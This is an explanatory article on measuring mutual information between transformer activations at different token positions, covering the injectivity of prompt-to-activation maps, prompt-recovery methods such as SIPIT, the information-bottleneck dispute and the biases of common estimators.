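# Information-theoretic analysis of activations across token positions in autoregressive language models

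## Activations, token positions and Shannon's measures of information

Information-theoretic analysis of activations across token positions is a family of methods for studying what happens inside a language model as it processes text. The model splits text into short pieces called tokens and, at each of its layers, computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Researchers treat these activations as random quantities and measure how much one reveals about another, such as how much the activation at the tenth token narrows down the activation at the fiftieth. The measures come from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses them to look for planning by examining how much information a model's activations contain about text it has yet to produce.

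### The grid of activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and the ones that generate text are autoregressive: given the tokens so far, they assign a probability to every possible next token. Write x(1), …, x(T) for the tokens of a text. Multiplying the model's conditional probabilities gives the probability of the whole text:

P(x(1), …, x(T)) = P(x(1)) · P(x(2) | x(1)) · … · P(x(T) | x(1), …, x(T−1))

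*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network computes these probabilities. A lookup table, the embedding matrix, first turns each token x(t) into a vector of d numbers, h(t, 0), which then passes through L layers. The activation h(t, l), which many papers call a hidden state, is the vector at position t after layer l. The activations for a text of T tokens form a grid with T columns, one for each position, and L + 1 rows, one for the embeddings and one for each layer.

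A layer never replaces the vector it receives. It adds something to it, and the running sum in a column goes by the name of the residual stream. Each layer makes two such additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in material from other columns:

m(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Σ(heads) Σ(s ≤ t) a(t, s) · h(s, l−1) · W

A layer has several parallel attention heads, each with its own weights a(t, s) and its own learned matrix W. To set the weights, a head computes a "query" vector from h(t, l−1) and a "key" vector from each h(s, l−1), then compares the query with each key. A better match gives a larger weight, and the weights for each position t add up to one. The matrix W determines which part of the source vector the head transfers to position t, and in what form. The restriction s ≤ t, called the causal mask, prevents a position from using information from later positions.

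The second addition comes from a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP:

h(t, l) = m(t, l) + MLP(m(t, l))

The MLP works on one column at a time. Modern models also rescale each column separately before each block, a step the formulas leave out. Attention is therefore the only operation in a layer that lets one position affect another.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts h(t, L) into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into a probability distribution p(t) over the next token. When the model generates text, it samples x(t+1) from p(t).

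Because of the mask, h(t, l) depends only on the prefix, the tokens x(1), …, x(t). The activations in the first column therefore depend only on the first token, at every layer, as Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) point out in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*.

### Two routes between positions

The explanatory blog post *information flow in transformers*, by nostalgebraist, uses the example text "Fido is a", which should continue with "dog". The token "a" alone could precede almost any noun, so the information that makes "dog" likely has to move from the first token position to the third.

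Attention lets the model use information from earlier columns, but layer l at position t can read those columns only as they stood after layer l−1. Although a generating model has already computed every layer of the column for "Fido" when it starts on "a", only the upper layers of the new column can read the upper-layer results for "Fido". nostalgebraist describes a resulting trade-off in which early layers receive lightly processed information and have most of the network left to process it, while late layers receive highly processed information and have little computation left to use it.

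The reason lies in training. During training the whole text is available from the start, so the hardware can compute row 1 for all positions at once, then row 2, and so on. If the bottom of column t needed the top of column t−1, each column would have to wait for the one before it, as happens in the older recurrent networks. Under the restriction, going row by row and going column by column produce the same numbers, and a model that learned in the first mode can generate in the second. (While generating, the software keeps the keys and the material that attention will carry across from old columns in memory, the "KV cache", so that it need not recompute them for every new token.)

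Generation opens another route. The sampled token x(t+1) re-enters the network at the bottom of the next column, and with it whatever the top of the previous column contributed to the choice. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, write the two routes as channels, which in the notation used above become:

- attention: h(s, l) → h(t, l+1), for s ≤ t
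- token feedback: h(t, L) → p(t) → x(t+1) → h(t+1, 0)

Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from a high layer can influence a lower layer at a later position only through token feedback. This channel is narrow because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. An activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has a capacity of 16,384 bits, though it may carry less information than that.

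Tirosh and colleagues tested the effect of a wider downward channel by modifying a network to receive, along with each token, a trimmed version of the previous output distribution. They gave two-layer models a starting arrangement of five objects and a series of rearrangements, and asked for the final arrangement. An ordinary transformer with eight times the training budget solved series of up to six steps but did no better than guessing at twelve or more. The modified network solved every length up to twelve, even though that same ordinary transformer had produced the distributions it trained on. The ordinary model had to answer in a single pass, without writing down intermediate arrangements, so the comparison measures the effect of having no downward channel at all. It does not show how much a model could recover by writing out intermediate arrangements in 17-bit tokens.

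When a model processes text it did not generate, the next token comes from that text regardless of p(t), so there is no token feedback. Activations recorded on a fixed corpus therefore come from a system with only one route between columns, compared with two during generation.

### Entropy, mutual information and their rules

Shannon's basic quantity is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random variable X:

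H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x))

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a certain outcome has zero, and n equally likely outcomes have log₂ n, the maximum for n outcomes. The 17-bit ceiling on a token is this maximum. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Subtracting it gives the mutual information:

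I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero only when X and Y are independent.

A faulty disk drive makes a good example. MacKay, in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, considers a drive that flips ten per cent of the bits written to it. Let X be a fair random bit and Y the copy that comes back. Someone who holds the copy knows that it is right with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is

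H(X|Y) = 0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.469 bits

The original and the copy therefore share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. This is less than 0.9, the fraction of bits that arrive intact, because the holder of the copy cannot tell which bits are correct. A drive that flipped half of all bits would still return the right value half the time, but its output would share no information with its input. A drive that flipped 90% of bits would preserve as much information as the first, because the holder could invert every bit. Mutual information is unchanged by any reversible recoding of a variable, whereas correlation would change sign between the 10% and 90% drives.

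Conditional mutual information measures what X and Y share once a third variable Z is known:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y, Z)

Conditional mutual information can be larger or smaller than the unconditional quantity. For an example where it is larger, suppose the drive also keeps an error flag E, equal to 1 whenever it flipped the bit. The flag alone gives no information about the original bit X, so I(X; E) = 0. But someone who already has the copy Y can use the flag to recover X exactly, so I(X; E | Y) = 0.469 bits, which is all the uncertainty about X that remained after seeing Y.

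The chain rule puts such pieces together:

I(X; Y, E) = I(X; Y) + I(X; E | Y) = 0.531 + 0.469 = 1 bit

Taking the flag first gives 0 + 1 instead. The total is the same, but the 1 is now assigned to the other variable. In the grid, the chain rule can likewise divide the information that a hundred earlier activations jointly carry about a later one into a hundred contributions, but the size of each depends on the order in which they are counted. Entropy, which measures average uncertainty, also has a chain rule, by which the entropy of a text is the sum of the entropies of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. An autoregressive model factors the probability of a text in the same way, into a product of conditional token probabilities.

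One more rule, the data-processing inequality, limits what computation can achieve. If Z comes from Y alone, perhaps with some independent noise, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If a second drive of the same kind copies the faulty copy Y, its output Z differs from the original X 18 per cent of the time, and the information shared with X falls from 0.531 to 0.320 bits. No processing of Y could have raised it above 0.531 bits. Z also tells someone who still has Y nothing more about X (I(X; Z | Y) = 0).

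For a network with fixed weights, the inequality implies that no activation in column t can contain more information about the coming text than the prefix does, because the network computes that activation from the prefix. Information can still increase from one layer to the next within a column. The activation h(t, l+1) depends on h(t, l) and also on what attention brings in from other columns, so the condition "from Y alone" fails. For example, the column for "a" contains nothing about Fido at layer 0 except what the word "a" implies, but it may contain the name one layer later. The inequality does hold between layers for a whole row of the grid up to position t, since each such row determines the next, and for the first column, which has no neighbours to its left.

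### One layer as a stochastic process

A stochastic process is an indexed collection of random variables, such as the daily temperatures in a city. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies this definition to a language model's output, with one random variable for the token at each position. In 2025, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong suggested treating activations the same way, in answer to a thread entitled *What's the right way to think about information theoretic quantities in neural networks?* The thread began with the problem that a trained network is a deterministic function, and Shannon's measures tend to lose their meaning for such functions.

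The thread's opening question mostly concerned the vertical axis of the grid, that is, how much a layer retains of the network's input. The answer turned to the horizontal one. Fix a layer l, let the model run, and regard h(1, l), h(2, l), … as successive values of a process whose time is the token position. One can then study the information between its past and its future:

I( h(1, l), …, h(t, l) ; h(t+1, l), …, h(T, l) )

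The answer also mentions conditional mutual information between parts of the process, and transfer entropy, a measure of directed influence between two series. To get a probability distribution over activations, it proposes pushing the distribution over tokens forward through the embedding, so that the probability of a set of vectors is the total probability of the tokens that map into it. The same construction works at higher layers, with prefixes in place of single tokens. The answer covers all this in a few sentences, with no experiment, and the contributor called the part on finding belief states (a predictor's probabilities for the hidden condition of whatever generates the data) "too vague" as it stood.

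Other researchers already collect data of this kind. *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recording 32 of the 1,024 numbers in each of four layers at each of 256 generation steps, then cleaning the data with standard procedures for brain-wave recordings. *Internal Planning in Language Models* treats blocks of activations as random variables and estimates the mutual information between simplified codes for them. Cagnetta and Acevedo use a simpler statistic, the average dot product between activations a given distance apart. They find that at long distances this average increases with layer depth, both in a small transformer on artificial data and in Google's Gemma 2 9B on ordinary text.

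Their work also shows that shared information between two positions doesn't prove that any passed from one to the other. At layer 0, before any attention has run, the dot product between two positions is already above zero, because it roughly measures how much more often than chance the same token appears at both. Similarly, a recipe that mentions flour near the top will probably mention an oven further down, so the activations for the two words share information from the start.

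The statistics of the process also change with position. *Priors in Time* (2025) found that, in two pretrained models, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rises steadily with position. Many standard results about stochastic processes assume stationarity, meaning that the statistics do not change over time. Where that assumption fails, an average over positions can be misleading.

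Another reply in the LessWrong thread summed up the remaining difficulty by asking, "mutual information of what, with what, given what?" For activations, answering even the first "what" requires identifying where the randomness comes from once the weights and the text are fixed. Another question is how to estimate these quantities for vectors of thousands of numbers from a limited sample of text. When two positions share information, it also has to be established whether the model carried it from one to the other, and whether the model uses it.

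## What makes an activation random, and why exact mutual information says little

With fixed weights and a fixed text, every activation in the grid is a fixed vector, so its entropy and its mutual information with anything else are both zero. These quantities can be nonzero only if something varies, and several things could.

| What varies | What stays fixed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| The text, drawn from a corpus | The weights | How do activations at different positions relate across many texts? |
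| The tokens the model samples | The weights and the prompt | How far do the model's earlier choices constrain its later ones? |
| The position within one text | The weights and the text | How varied are the activations along this text, and how are those a given distance apart related? |
| Noise added to the activations | The weights | How much information survives a disturbance of a given size? |
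| The weights | The training procedure | What do the networks that training could have produced have in common? |

Depending on these choices, the same activation can share zero bits or many bits with later activations. Suppose a model continues the prompt "Fido is a" many times, sampling different tokens each time. The activation for "Fido" is the same every time, so it shares zero bits with any activation in the continuations, even if the model uses it at every step. If the texts come from a corpus instead, the first word varies, and its activation can share many bits with later ones.

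Mutual information under random weights is better suited to studying a training procedure than to studying how one particular network works. Two training runs may produce networks that solve a task by different internal mechanisms, and an average over both does not accurately describe either network.

Pooling positions requires few texts, since a text of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 vectors. But it treats those vectors as draws from one distribution, which assumes stationarity. When that assumption fails, pooling can produce positive mutual information even if the mutual information at every position is zero. Suppose that activations in the first half of every text fall into cluster A and those in the second half into cluster B. The cluster at any given position is then certain, so the clusters at two neighbouring positions have zero mutual information. But pooling all neighbouring pairs from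 a text gives about half AA and half BB, so the cluster at one position predicts the cluster at the next, and the mutual information is about one bit.

Real activations are nonstationary in this way. *Priors in Time* found that the correlation between activations a fixed distance apart depended on their position in the text. In artificial series made to be stationary, the correlation barely changed with position. The preceding 500 activations also explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one, so pooled vectors are far from independent.

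### The injectivity theorem

Drawing texts from a corpus avoids the stationarity assumption, but exact mutual information then depends on the texts and hardly at all on the model. The argument uses a theorem from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved there that the map from a prompt to the last-layer activation at its final token is injective with probability one. Injective means that two different prompts never give the same activation. Because of the causal mask, the activation at position t is also the final activation of the prefix that ends there, so the result covers every column of the grid.

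The proof treats the distance between the final activations of two different prompts as a function of the weights. The operations in a typical transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that means the function equals a power series near every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts therefore proves that the settings that give them the same final activation have no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. For example, if the prompts differ only at an early token, a single attention head carries the difference to the last position.

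Randomly chosen initial weights then produce a collision with probability zero. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, can distort the space of weights, but it cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume, so training does not create collisions either. Because vocabulary and context length are limited, there are finitely many prompt pairs, so the result for one pair extends to all of them.

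The theorem requires a model with real-analytic components, activations of at least four numbers, and at least one attention head per layer. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must take a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 language models and found that all of them use real-analytic functions in their MLPs. An engineer could still build a collision, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

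The original theorem concerns the last layer. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that, at each layer, either some pair of prompts collides at every setting of the weights, or almost every setting keeps all prompts apart. Layer 0 has unavoidable collisions, since "a dog" and "the dog" have the same embedding at their last token. From layer 1 onwards, the construction by Nikolaou's group rules out unavoidable collisions, because the difference between prompts is present by the end of the first layer and the remaining layers pass it on unchanged. Von Strauss also notes that the proof doesn't cover some common training practices, including gradient clipping (capping the size of an update) and low-precision updates. For many production models, the theorem is therefore a strong reason to expect injectivity but not a strict guarantee.

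Experiments support that expectation. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final-token activations of every pair of prompts in a set of 100,000 from Wikipedia, web text and Python code. They found no collisions among these roughly 5 billion pairs in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They then appended every vocabulary token to each of the ten prompts with the closest activations, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion of the resulting pairs.

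The same group also tested prompts that should have made collisions likely. They placed 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" regardless of the passage, but the final activations remained distinct in all three models tested. The activation at "lazy" therefore depends on the passage, even though the passage has no bearing on the prediction.

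### From injectivity to the entropy of the prefix

Let s and t be two positions with s before t, and let l be any layer from 1 upwards. Three premises then fix the mutual information between their activations:

1. The network computes h(s, l) from the prefix x(1), …, x(s) alone, so someone who knows that prefix has no uncertainty about h(s, l).
2. The map from prefixes to activations is injective, so someone who knows h(t, l) has no uncertainty about x(1), …, x(t).
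3. The prefix up to s is the opening part of the prefix up to t.

Given h(t, l), one could in principle recover the whole prefix, delete everything after position s and run the network on the rest to obtain h(s, l). The conditional entropy of h(s, l) given h(t, l) is therefore zero. By injectivity, the entropy of h(s, l) itself equals that of its prefix, so

I(h(s, l); h(t, l)) = H(h(s, l)) − 0 = H(x(1), …, x(s))

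The right-hand side does not contain t, l or the model's weights. In every layer after the embeddings, the activation at position 10 therefore shares exactly as much information with the activation at position 11 as with the one at position 5,000. Injectivity already holds at random initialisation, so an untrained network has the same mutual information as a trained one on the same corpus. For a corpus of 100,000 equally likely texts with distinct openings, the value is log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, whatever the model.

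Conditioning on a position u between s and t does not help, because h(u, l) determines h(s, l), so I(h(s, l); h(t, l) | h(u, l)) = 0. Transfer entropy from one lossless layer to another is zero for the same reason. Pooling positions is also uninformative, because all the activations along a text are distinct. A text of 1,025 tokens has 1,024 neighbouring pairs, and the mutual information between the two activations in a pair is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which is just the information needed to tell the pairs apart.

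A three-token example shows how little we can learn about prediction from exact mutual information. Let x(1), x(2) and x(3) be independent fair coin tosses, so no token helps predict another. At the embedding layer, each activation depends only on its own token. In a lossless later layer, each activation determines all the tokens up to its position.

| Positions | Bits shared at the embedding layer | Bits shared in a lossless later layer |
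|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 |

The two bits in the last row are the tosses x(1) and x(2), which both activations encode. Knowing h(2, l) still gives no help in guessing x(3). A lossless layer can be as simple as this, with one number per activation:

h(2, l) = x(2) + 0.01 · x(1)

h(3, l) = x(3) + 0.01 · x(2) + 0.0001 · x(1)

Exact mutual information gives the faint trace of x(1) in the fourth decimal place of h(3, l) the same weight as x(3) itself.

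### Continuous inputs and the information-bottleneck dispute

For continuous inputs, exact mutual information can be infinite. When a network computes one continuous quantity from another, the input can determine all of the output's infinitely many digits. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, describes a proof that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer's activation is infinite for many common network types. For text it stays finite because tokens are discrete, so a prefix of limited length has finite entropy.

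A dispute about image classifiers and other small networks made the problem prominent. According to the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, a good layer keeps only the information in its input that helps predict the correct label. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby tracked how much information the layers of a small network carried about the input and the label during training. They divided the range of activations into bins to get finite estimates. Information about the label rose quickly, and then information about the input fell over a long "compression" phase, which they linked to the network's ability to handle new data.

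Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that networks of ReLU units, a very common type, showed no such compression, and they disputed the link to performance on new data. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues studied networks with added noise, in which the information is finite, and linked compression to the clustering of activations. Geiger reviewed the studies and concluded that the reported compression was often geometric, meaning that activations shrank or bunched together, and that a true loss of information could often be ruled out. He found the evidence for a causal link between compression and good performance less convincing than the evidence against one.

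Geiger illustrates the effect of bin size with 512 data points in four equally common classes. If a network maps the points to distinct activations, the exact mutual information between input and activation is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. The binned estimate is also about 9 bits if the bins are small enough that each point has its own. If the activations form one tight cluster per class and each cluster falls into its own bin, the estimate is 2 bits. If one bin holds all the activations, it is 0. Shrinking all the activations has the same effect as enlarging the bins, so an estimate that falls during training may show only that the activations have moved closer together.

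*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) describes a separate weakness that would remain even if all the quantities were finite and known. If the input fully determines the label, a variable that copies the label some of the time and otherwise outputs a constant is an optimal bottleneck, so a representation can meet the theory's criterion and still be uninteresting. This objection is weaker for next-token prediction, where a prefix usually allows several continuations.

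The injectivity theorem is another argument against explaining language models as compression, since a lossless network discards nothing about its prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues propose that learning rearranges information instead. They ran GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts, each with 1,000 different one-token endings. From the first layer to the last, the smallest distance between the resulting activations grew from 1.85 to 4.64 on average, while their intrinsic dimension fell from about 21 to 16.

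### Does finite precision restore the loss?

The theorem treats activations as vectors of real numbers, but computers store rounded ones, and rounding must eventually make some prefixes collide. An activation of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ possible values. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are more prefixes than that once their length reaches 987 tokens. But nearly all of those prefixes are gibberish that no corpus contains, and mutual information depends on how often the prefixes that do occur collide. Each rounded activation, taken alone, may leave some uncertainty about the prefix. The mutual information between two activations falls short of the prefix entropy by at most the sum of those two uncertainties. A few collisions among billions of pairs of prefixes would barely change the mutual information.

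Rounding much more coarsely than usual causes few collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits per number and a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, to as few as 4 bits, and found no collisions.

In von Strauss's measurements, the hardest pairs of prompts to separate moved closer together, relative to the number of tokens in which they differed, as prompts grew longer. The activations of two long prompts can therefore avoid colliding but still differ so little that modest noise would hide the difference.

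### Recovering a prompt in practice

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested whether the information can be extracted, since one could object that information nobody can extract should not count. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. It starts at the first position and tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. It uses gradients to decide which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also succeeded but took over an hour.

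Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjusted an artificial embedding until the network's output matches the target, then looked for a real token nearby. On ten-token web texts, their method recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly with 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps. It failed mostly on common function words, whose embeddings lie close to many others, and recovered content words almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which the two methods were compared, and was at least 27 times faster.

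Both methods need the activation at every position, so that they have only one unknown token to find at each step. The derivation above relies on the stronger claim that the entire prefix can be recovered from a single activation. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 100,000, that means searching among 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Nikolaou and colleagues say their theorem guarantees a unique answer, but they leave finding it efficiently to future work.

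Mutual information does not measure this difficulty. By Shannon's measure, an encrypted file and its key together contain all the information in the original, however long decryption takes. SIPIT can rerun the network on thousands of candidate tokens, but a later layer has only one pass through fixed matrices and a small MLP to use what an earlier activation contains. Exact mutual information is therefore an upper bound on what one position could reveal about another, and the model may use only a small part of that information.

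### Noise, coarse-graining and restricted readers

All the usual remedies give up exactness. Kolchinsky and colleagues recommend two of them for continuous activations, adding noise and rounding. In the three-coin example, positions 2 and 3 share two bits at full precision. After rounding to two decimal places, h(3, l) loses its trace of x(1), and the positions share only one bit, the toss x(2). After rounding to whole numbers, each activation reflects only its own token, and the positions share no information. The dependence on bin size that made the bottleneck results hard to interpret is useful here because it separates prominent information from faint traces.

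This kind of coarse-graining replaces each activation with a simpler code, which may be a bin, a cluster or an entry in a learned codebook. The result then describes the codes, and rules that hold for exact information can fail. Suppose the next layer multiplies both activations in the coin example by 100. This step is reversible and adds no information, but if activations are rounded to whole numbers, the two positions share one bit after the multiplication and none before it. Geiger warns that estimates need not satisfy the data-processing inequality even when the true quantities do.

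Changes of scale like this also occur in real models. Von Strauss found that distances between activations grow with depth largely because the vectors get longer, and that the distances stay roughly stable once he corrects for length. With a fixed bin size, the estimated information could therefore rise from layer to layer when only the scale has changed. Longer vectors may also partly explain the growing distances that Nikolaou's group measured in GPT-2.

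Noise has a similar effect to rounding. If A is an activation that the network computes from a text X, and ε is independent noise, then

I(X; A + ε) = H(A + ε) − H(ε)

where H is the version of entropy for continuous variables. Roughly speaking, the difference measures how many noise-sized cells the activations occupy. Differences much smaller than the noise stop counting, so the size and shape of the noise determine the result.

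Bell (2026) studied this trade-off in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, with the aim of protecting users' prompts. An inverter with access to the full sequence of activations recovered 94% of GPT-2 prefixes exactly. It recovered none when noise was scaled separately for each number in the activation, according to how sensitive the model's predictions were to that number. However, none of the 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise that Bell tried on single activations preserved both moderate privacy and moderately good predictions.

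The same work shows that how often an attacker can identify a prompt from noisy activations depends on the attacker's method. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who matched activations by plain distance succeeded 7% of the time under one type of noise, compared with 93–95% under other noise that disturbed the predictions equally. An attacker who knew the shape of the noise could discount the affected directions and identified the prompt every time. The noisy activations therefore still contained the information, even though matching by plain distance usually failed to recover it.

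The remaining remedy builds such limits into the measure. Usable information, or V-information, measures only how much a chosen family of predictors, such as linear functions of the activation, can reduce uncertainty. In the three-coin example, a reader restricted to the whole-number part of h(3, l) gets one bit, x(3), while an unrestricted reader gets three.

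## Estimating information from samples of activations

After deciding what varies and how much detail to keep, a researcher must still estimate the information from a sample. Suppose the sample consists of N texts, each of which supplies one pair of vectors, X = h(10, l) and Y = h(50, l). An estimator uses these N pairs to approximate I(X; Y). The common estimators rest on different assumptions, and most of them work poorly on vectors with as many dimensions as activations have.

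### Counting

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, sorts the values of X and Y into bins and treats the observed frequencies as probabilities:

Î = Σ p̂(i, j) · log₂( p̂(i, j) / (p̂(i) · p̂(j)) )

Here p̂(i, j) is the fraction of pairs with X in bin i and Y in bin j. Binning discards detail, which lowers the estimated information, while counting a limited sample raises it because chance coincidences look like dependence.

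Tossing two independent coins twice shows the second error. With probability 1/4, both coins change face between tosses, and the plug-in estimate of their mutual information is one bit. Otherwise, at least one coin shows the same face twice, and the estimate is zero. The estimate therefore averages 0.25 bits, although the true value is zero. Because the estimate can't be negative, no sample offsets the overestimates.

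For two independent codes with K values each, the average overshoot is about (K − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits when the number of texts, N, is large compared with K². With 100 clusters for each position and 100,000 texts, the overshoot is only 0.07 bits. With 1,000 clusters, most of the million possible combinations never occur in the sample, and the estimate is about 3.4 bits too high.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, note that binned estimates approach the true value if the sample grows first and then the bins shrink. If the bins shrink first, every sampled pair ends up in its own cell and the estimate is log₂ N for N pairs, whatever the data. Binning each number in an activation separately causes this problem immediately, since two bins for each of 1,024 numbers make 2¹⁰²⁴ cells. Estimating information by counting therefore requires mapping activations to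 a much smaller set of values, such as cluster labels or entries in a learned codebook.

### The Gaussian formula

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine the mutual information:

I(X; Y) = ½ · log₂( det Σ(X) · det Σ(Y) / det Σ(X, Y) )

Σ(X) and Σ(Y) are the covariance matrices of X and Y, and Σ(X, Y) is the covariance matrix of the two vectors joined into one. When X and Y are single numbers with correlation r, the formula reduces to −½ · log₂(1 − r²).

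The formula detects only linear relationships. If X is a Gaussian random variable and Y is X with a randomly chosen sign, their correlation is zero and so is the estimate, even though Y determines the absolute value of X.

Long vectors also bias this estimate upward. For two independent Gaussian vectors of 1,024 numbers, 100,000 pairs give an average estimate of about 7.6 bits, because the formula adds up a million small chance correlations. A real correlation of 0.1 between each number in X and its counterpart in Y would contribute 7.4 bits. With 2,048 pairs or fewer, det Σ(X, Y) is zero and the formula cannot be used. Keeping only a few leading directions of each vector avoids the problem but ignores the other directions.

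### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov's group avoided both bins and Gaussians. Their KSG estimator, named after the three authors' initials, finds each pair's k-th nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two pairs to be the larger of their X-distance and their Y-distance. It then counts how many samples lie closer than that in X alone, n(x), and in Y alone, n(y):

Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ ψ(n(x) + 1) + ψ(n(y) + 1) ]

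The digamma function ψ is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the estimate is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If X and Y depend strongly on each other, few samples are close in one without being close in the other, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

In Kraskov and colleagues' tests, the estimate averaged zero for every pair of independent variables they tried, and they conjecture that this holds in general. The method assumes that the probability density is roughly constant within each neighbourhood. This assumption fails in many dimensions, where even the nearest neighbour is far away. According to *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019), the upper bound on the bias shrinks only as N to the power −1/(d(X) + d(Y)), where N is the number of samples and d(X) and d(Y)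 are the lengths of the vectors. Halving the bound takes about a million times as many samples for two vectors of ten numbers, and 2²⁰⁴⁸ times as many for two of 1,024.

### Neural critics

Another approach compares matched pairs, where X and Y come from the same text, with mismatched pairs from different texts. A neural network called a critic assigns each pair a score T. For any critic, a theorem by Donsker and Varadhan states that

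I(X; Y) ≥ E[T over matched pairs] − ln E[e^T over mismatched pairs]

in nats, with equality for the best possible critic. *MINE* (2018) introduced the estimator of that name, which trains the critic to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

InfoNCE, also known as CPC, gives the critic a multiple-choice task instead. From a batch of n matched pairs, the critic has to pick the partner of each X out of all n candidates. With f for the critic's (positive) score, the estimate is

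Î = average over i of ln( f(x(i), y(i)) / [ (1/n) · Σ(j) f(x(i), y(j)) ] )

The score in the numerator also appears in the sum in the denominator, so the ratio cannot exceed n and the estimate cannot exceed ln n nats. With a batch of 128 pairs, the estimate can be at most 7 bits.

MINE has no such ceiling, but its estimates are unstable because its second term is an average of exponentials, which a few rare mismatched pairs with high scores can dominate. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that the variance can grow exponentially with the true mutual information. Keeping the variance steady requires a batch size proportional to 2^I, where I is the mutual information in bits, or about a million pairs at 20 bits. A richer critic can come closer to the best possible one but increases the sampling error, as *Neural Estimation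 and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) explains. MINE is guaranteed to stay below the true value only in the limit of large samples.

Song and Ermon also proposed three tests that don't require knowing the true value. An estimate should be zero for independent variables, should not rise when the variables are processed, and should double for two independent copies of the same pair. None of the estimators they tried on images passed all three, and critic-based estimators failed the doubling test when the information was high. *MIST* (2025), an estimator that is itself a trained network, roughly passes the independence test but not the other two.

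### HSIC

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, needs neither a critic nor a probability density. It starts from an N × N table K of similarities between the X-vectors,

K(i, j) = exp( −‖x(i) − x(j)‖² / 2σ² )

and a similar table L for the Y-vectors. With C as the matrix that subtracts row and column averages,

HSIC = trace(K · C · L · C) / (N − 1)²

HSIC is large when texts with similar X also have similar Y. With this kernel, its exact value for the whole distribution is zero only if X and Y are independent, so it is useful for testing independence.

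No general formula converts HSIC into bits. HSIC doesn't satisfy a chain rule, and its value depends on the width σ. If σ is very small, each text resembles only itself, and HSIC approaches 1/(N − 1) for any set of distinct activations, whether or not they are dependent. If σ is very large, all texts look alike and HSIC approaches zero. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves mutual information unchanged but changes HSIC at a fixed width. A rise in HSIC from 0.02 to 0.04 between two layers therefore doesn't mean the shared information has doubled.

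Duda, Bracha and Przybysz (2025), in *Linear cost mutual information estimation and independence test*, point out that research on the information bottleneck adopted HSIC because it was practical to compute, although it measures something other than mutual information. They propose approximating mutual information by a sum of squared correlation-like moments. They subtract the estimated sampling variance from these squares, which come out too high in a finite sample. The approximation uses only the first term of a series for the logarithm, so it works best when dependence is weak.

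### The log N limit

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that no choice of estimator can avoid. They consider methods that guarantee a lower bound, meaning a number that stays below the true mutual information with 99% confidence whatever the distribution. From N ≥ 50 pairs, any such method returns at most

2 · ln N + 5 nats

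with a probability of at least 96%. For bounds of the Donsker–Varadhan type, which MINE uses, the limit is lower still, at ln N nats.

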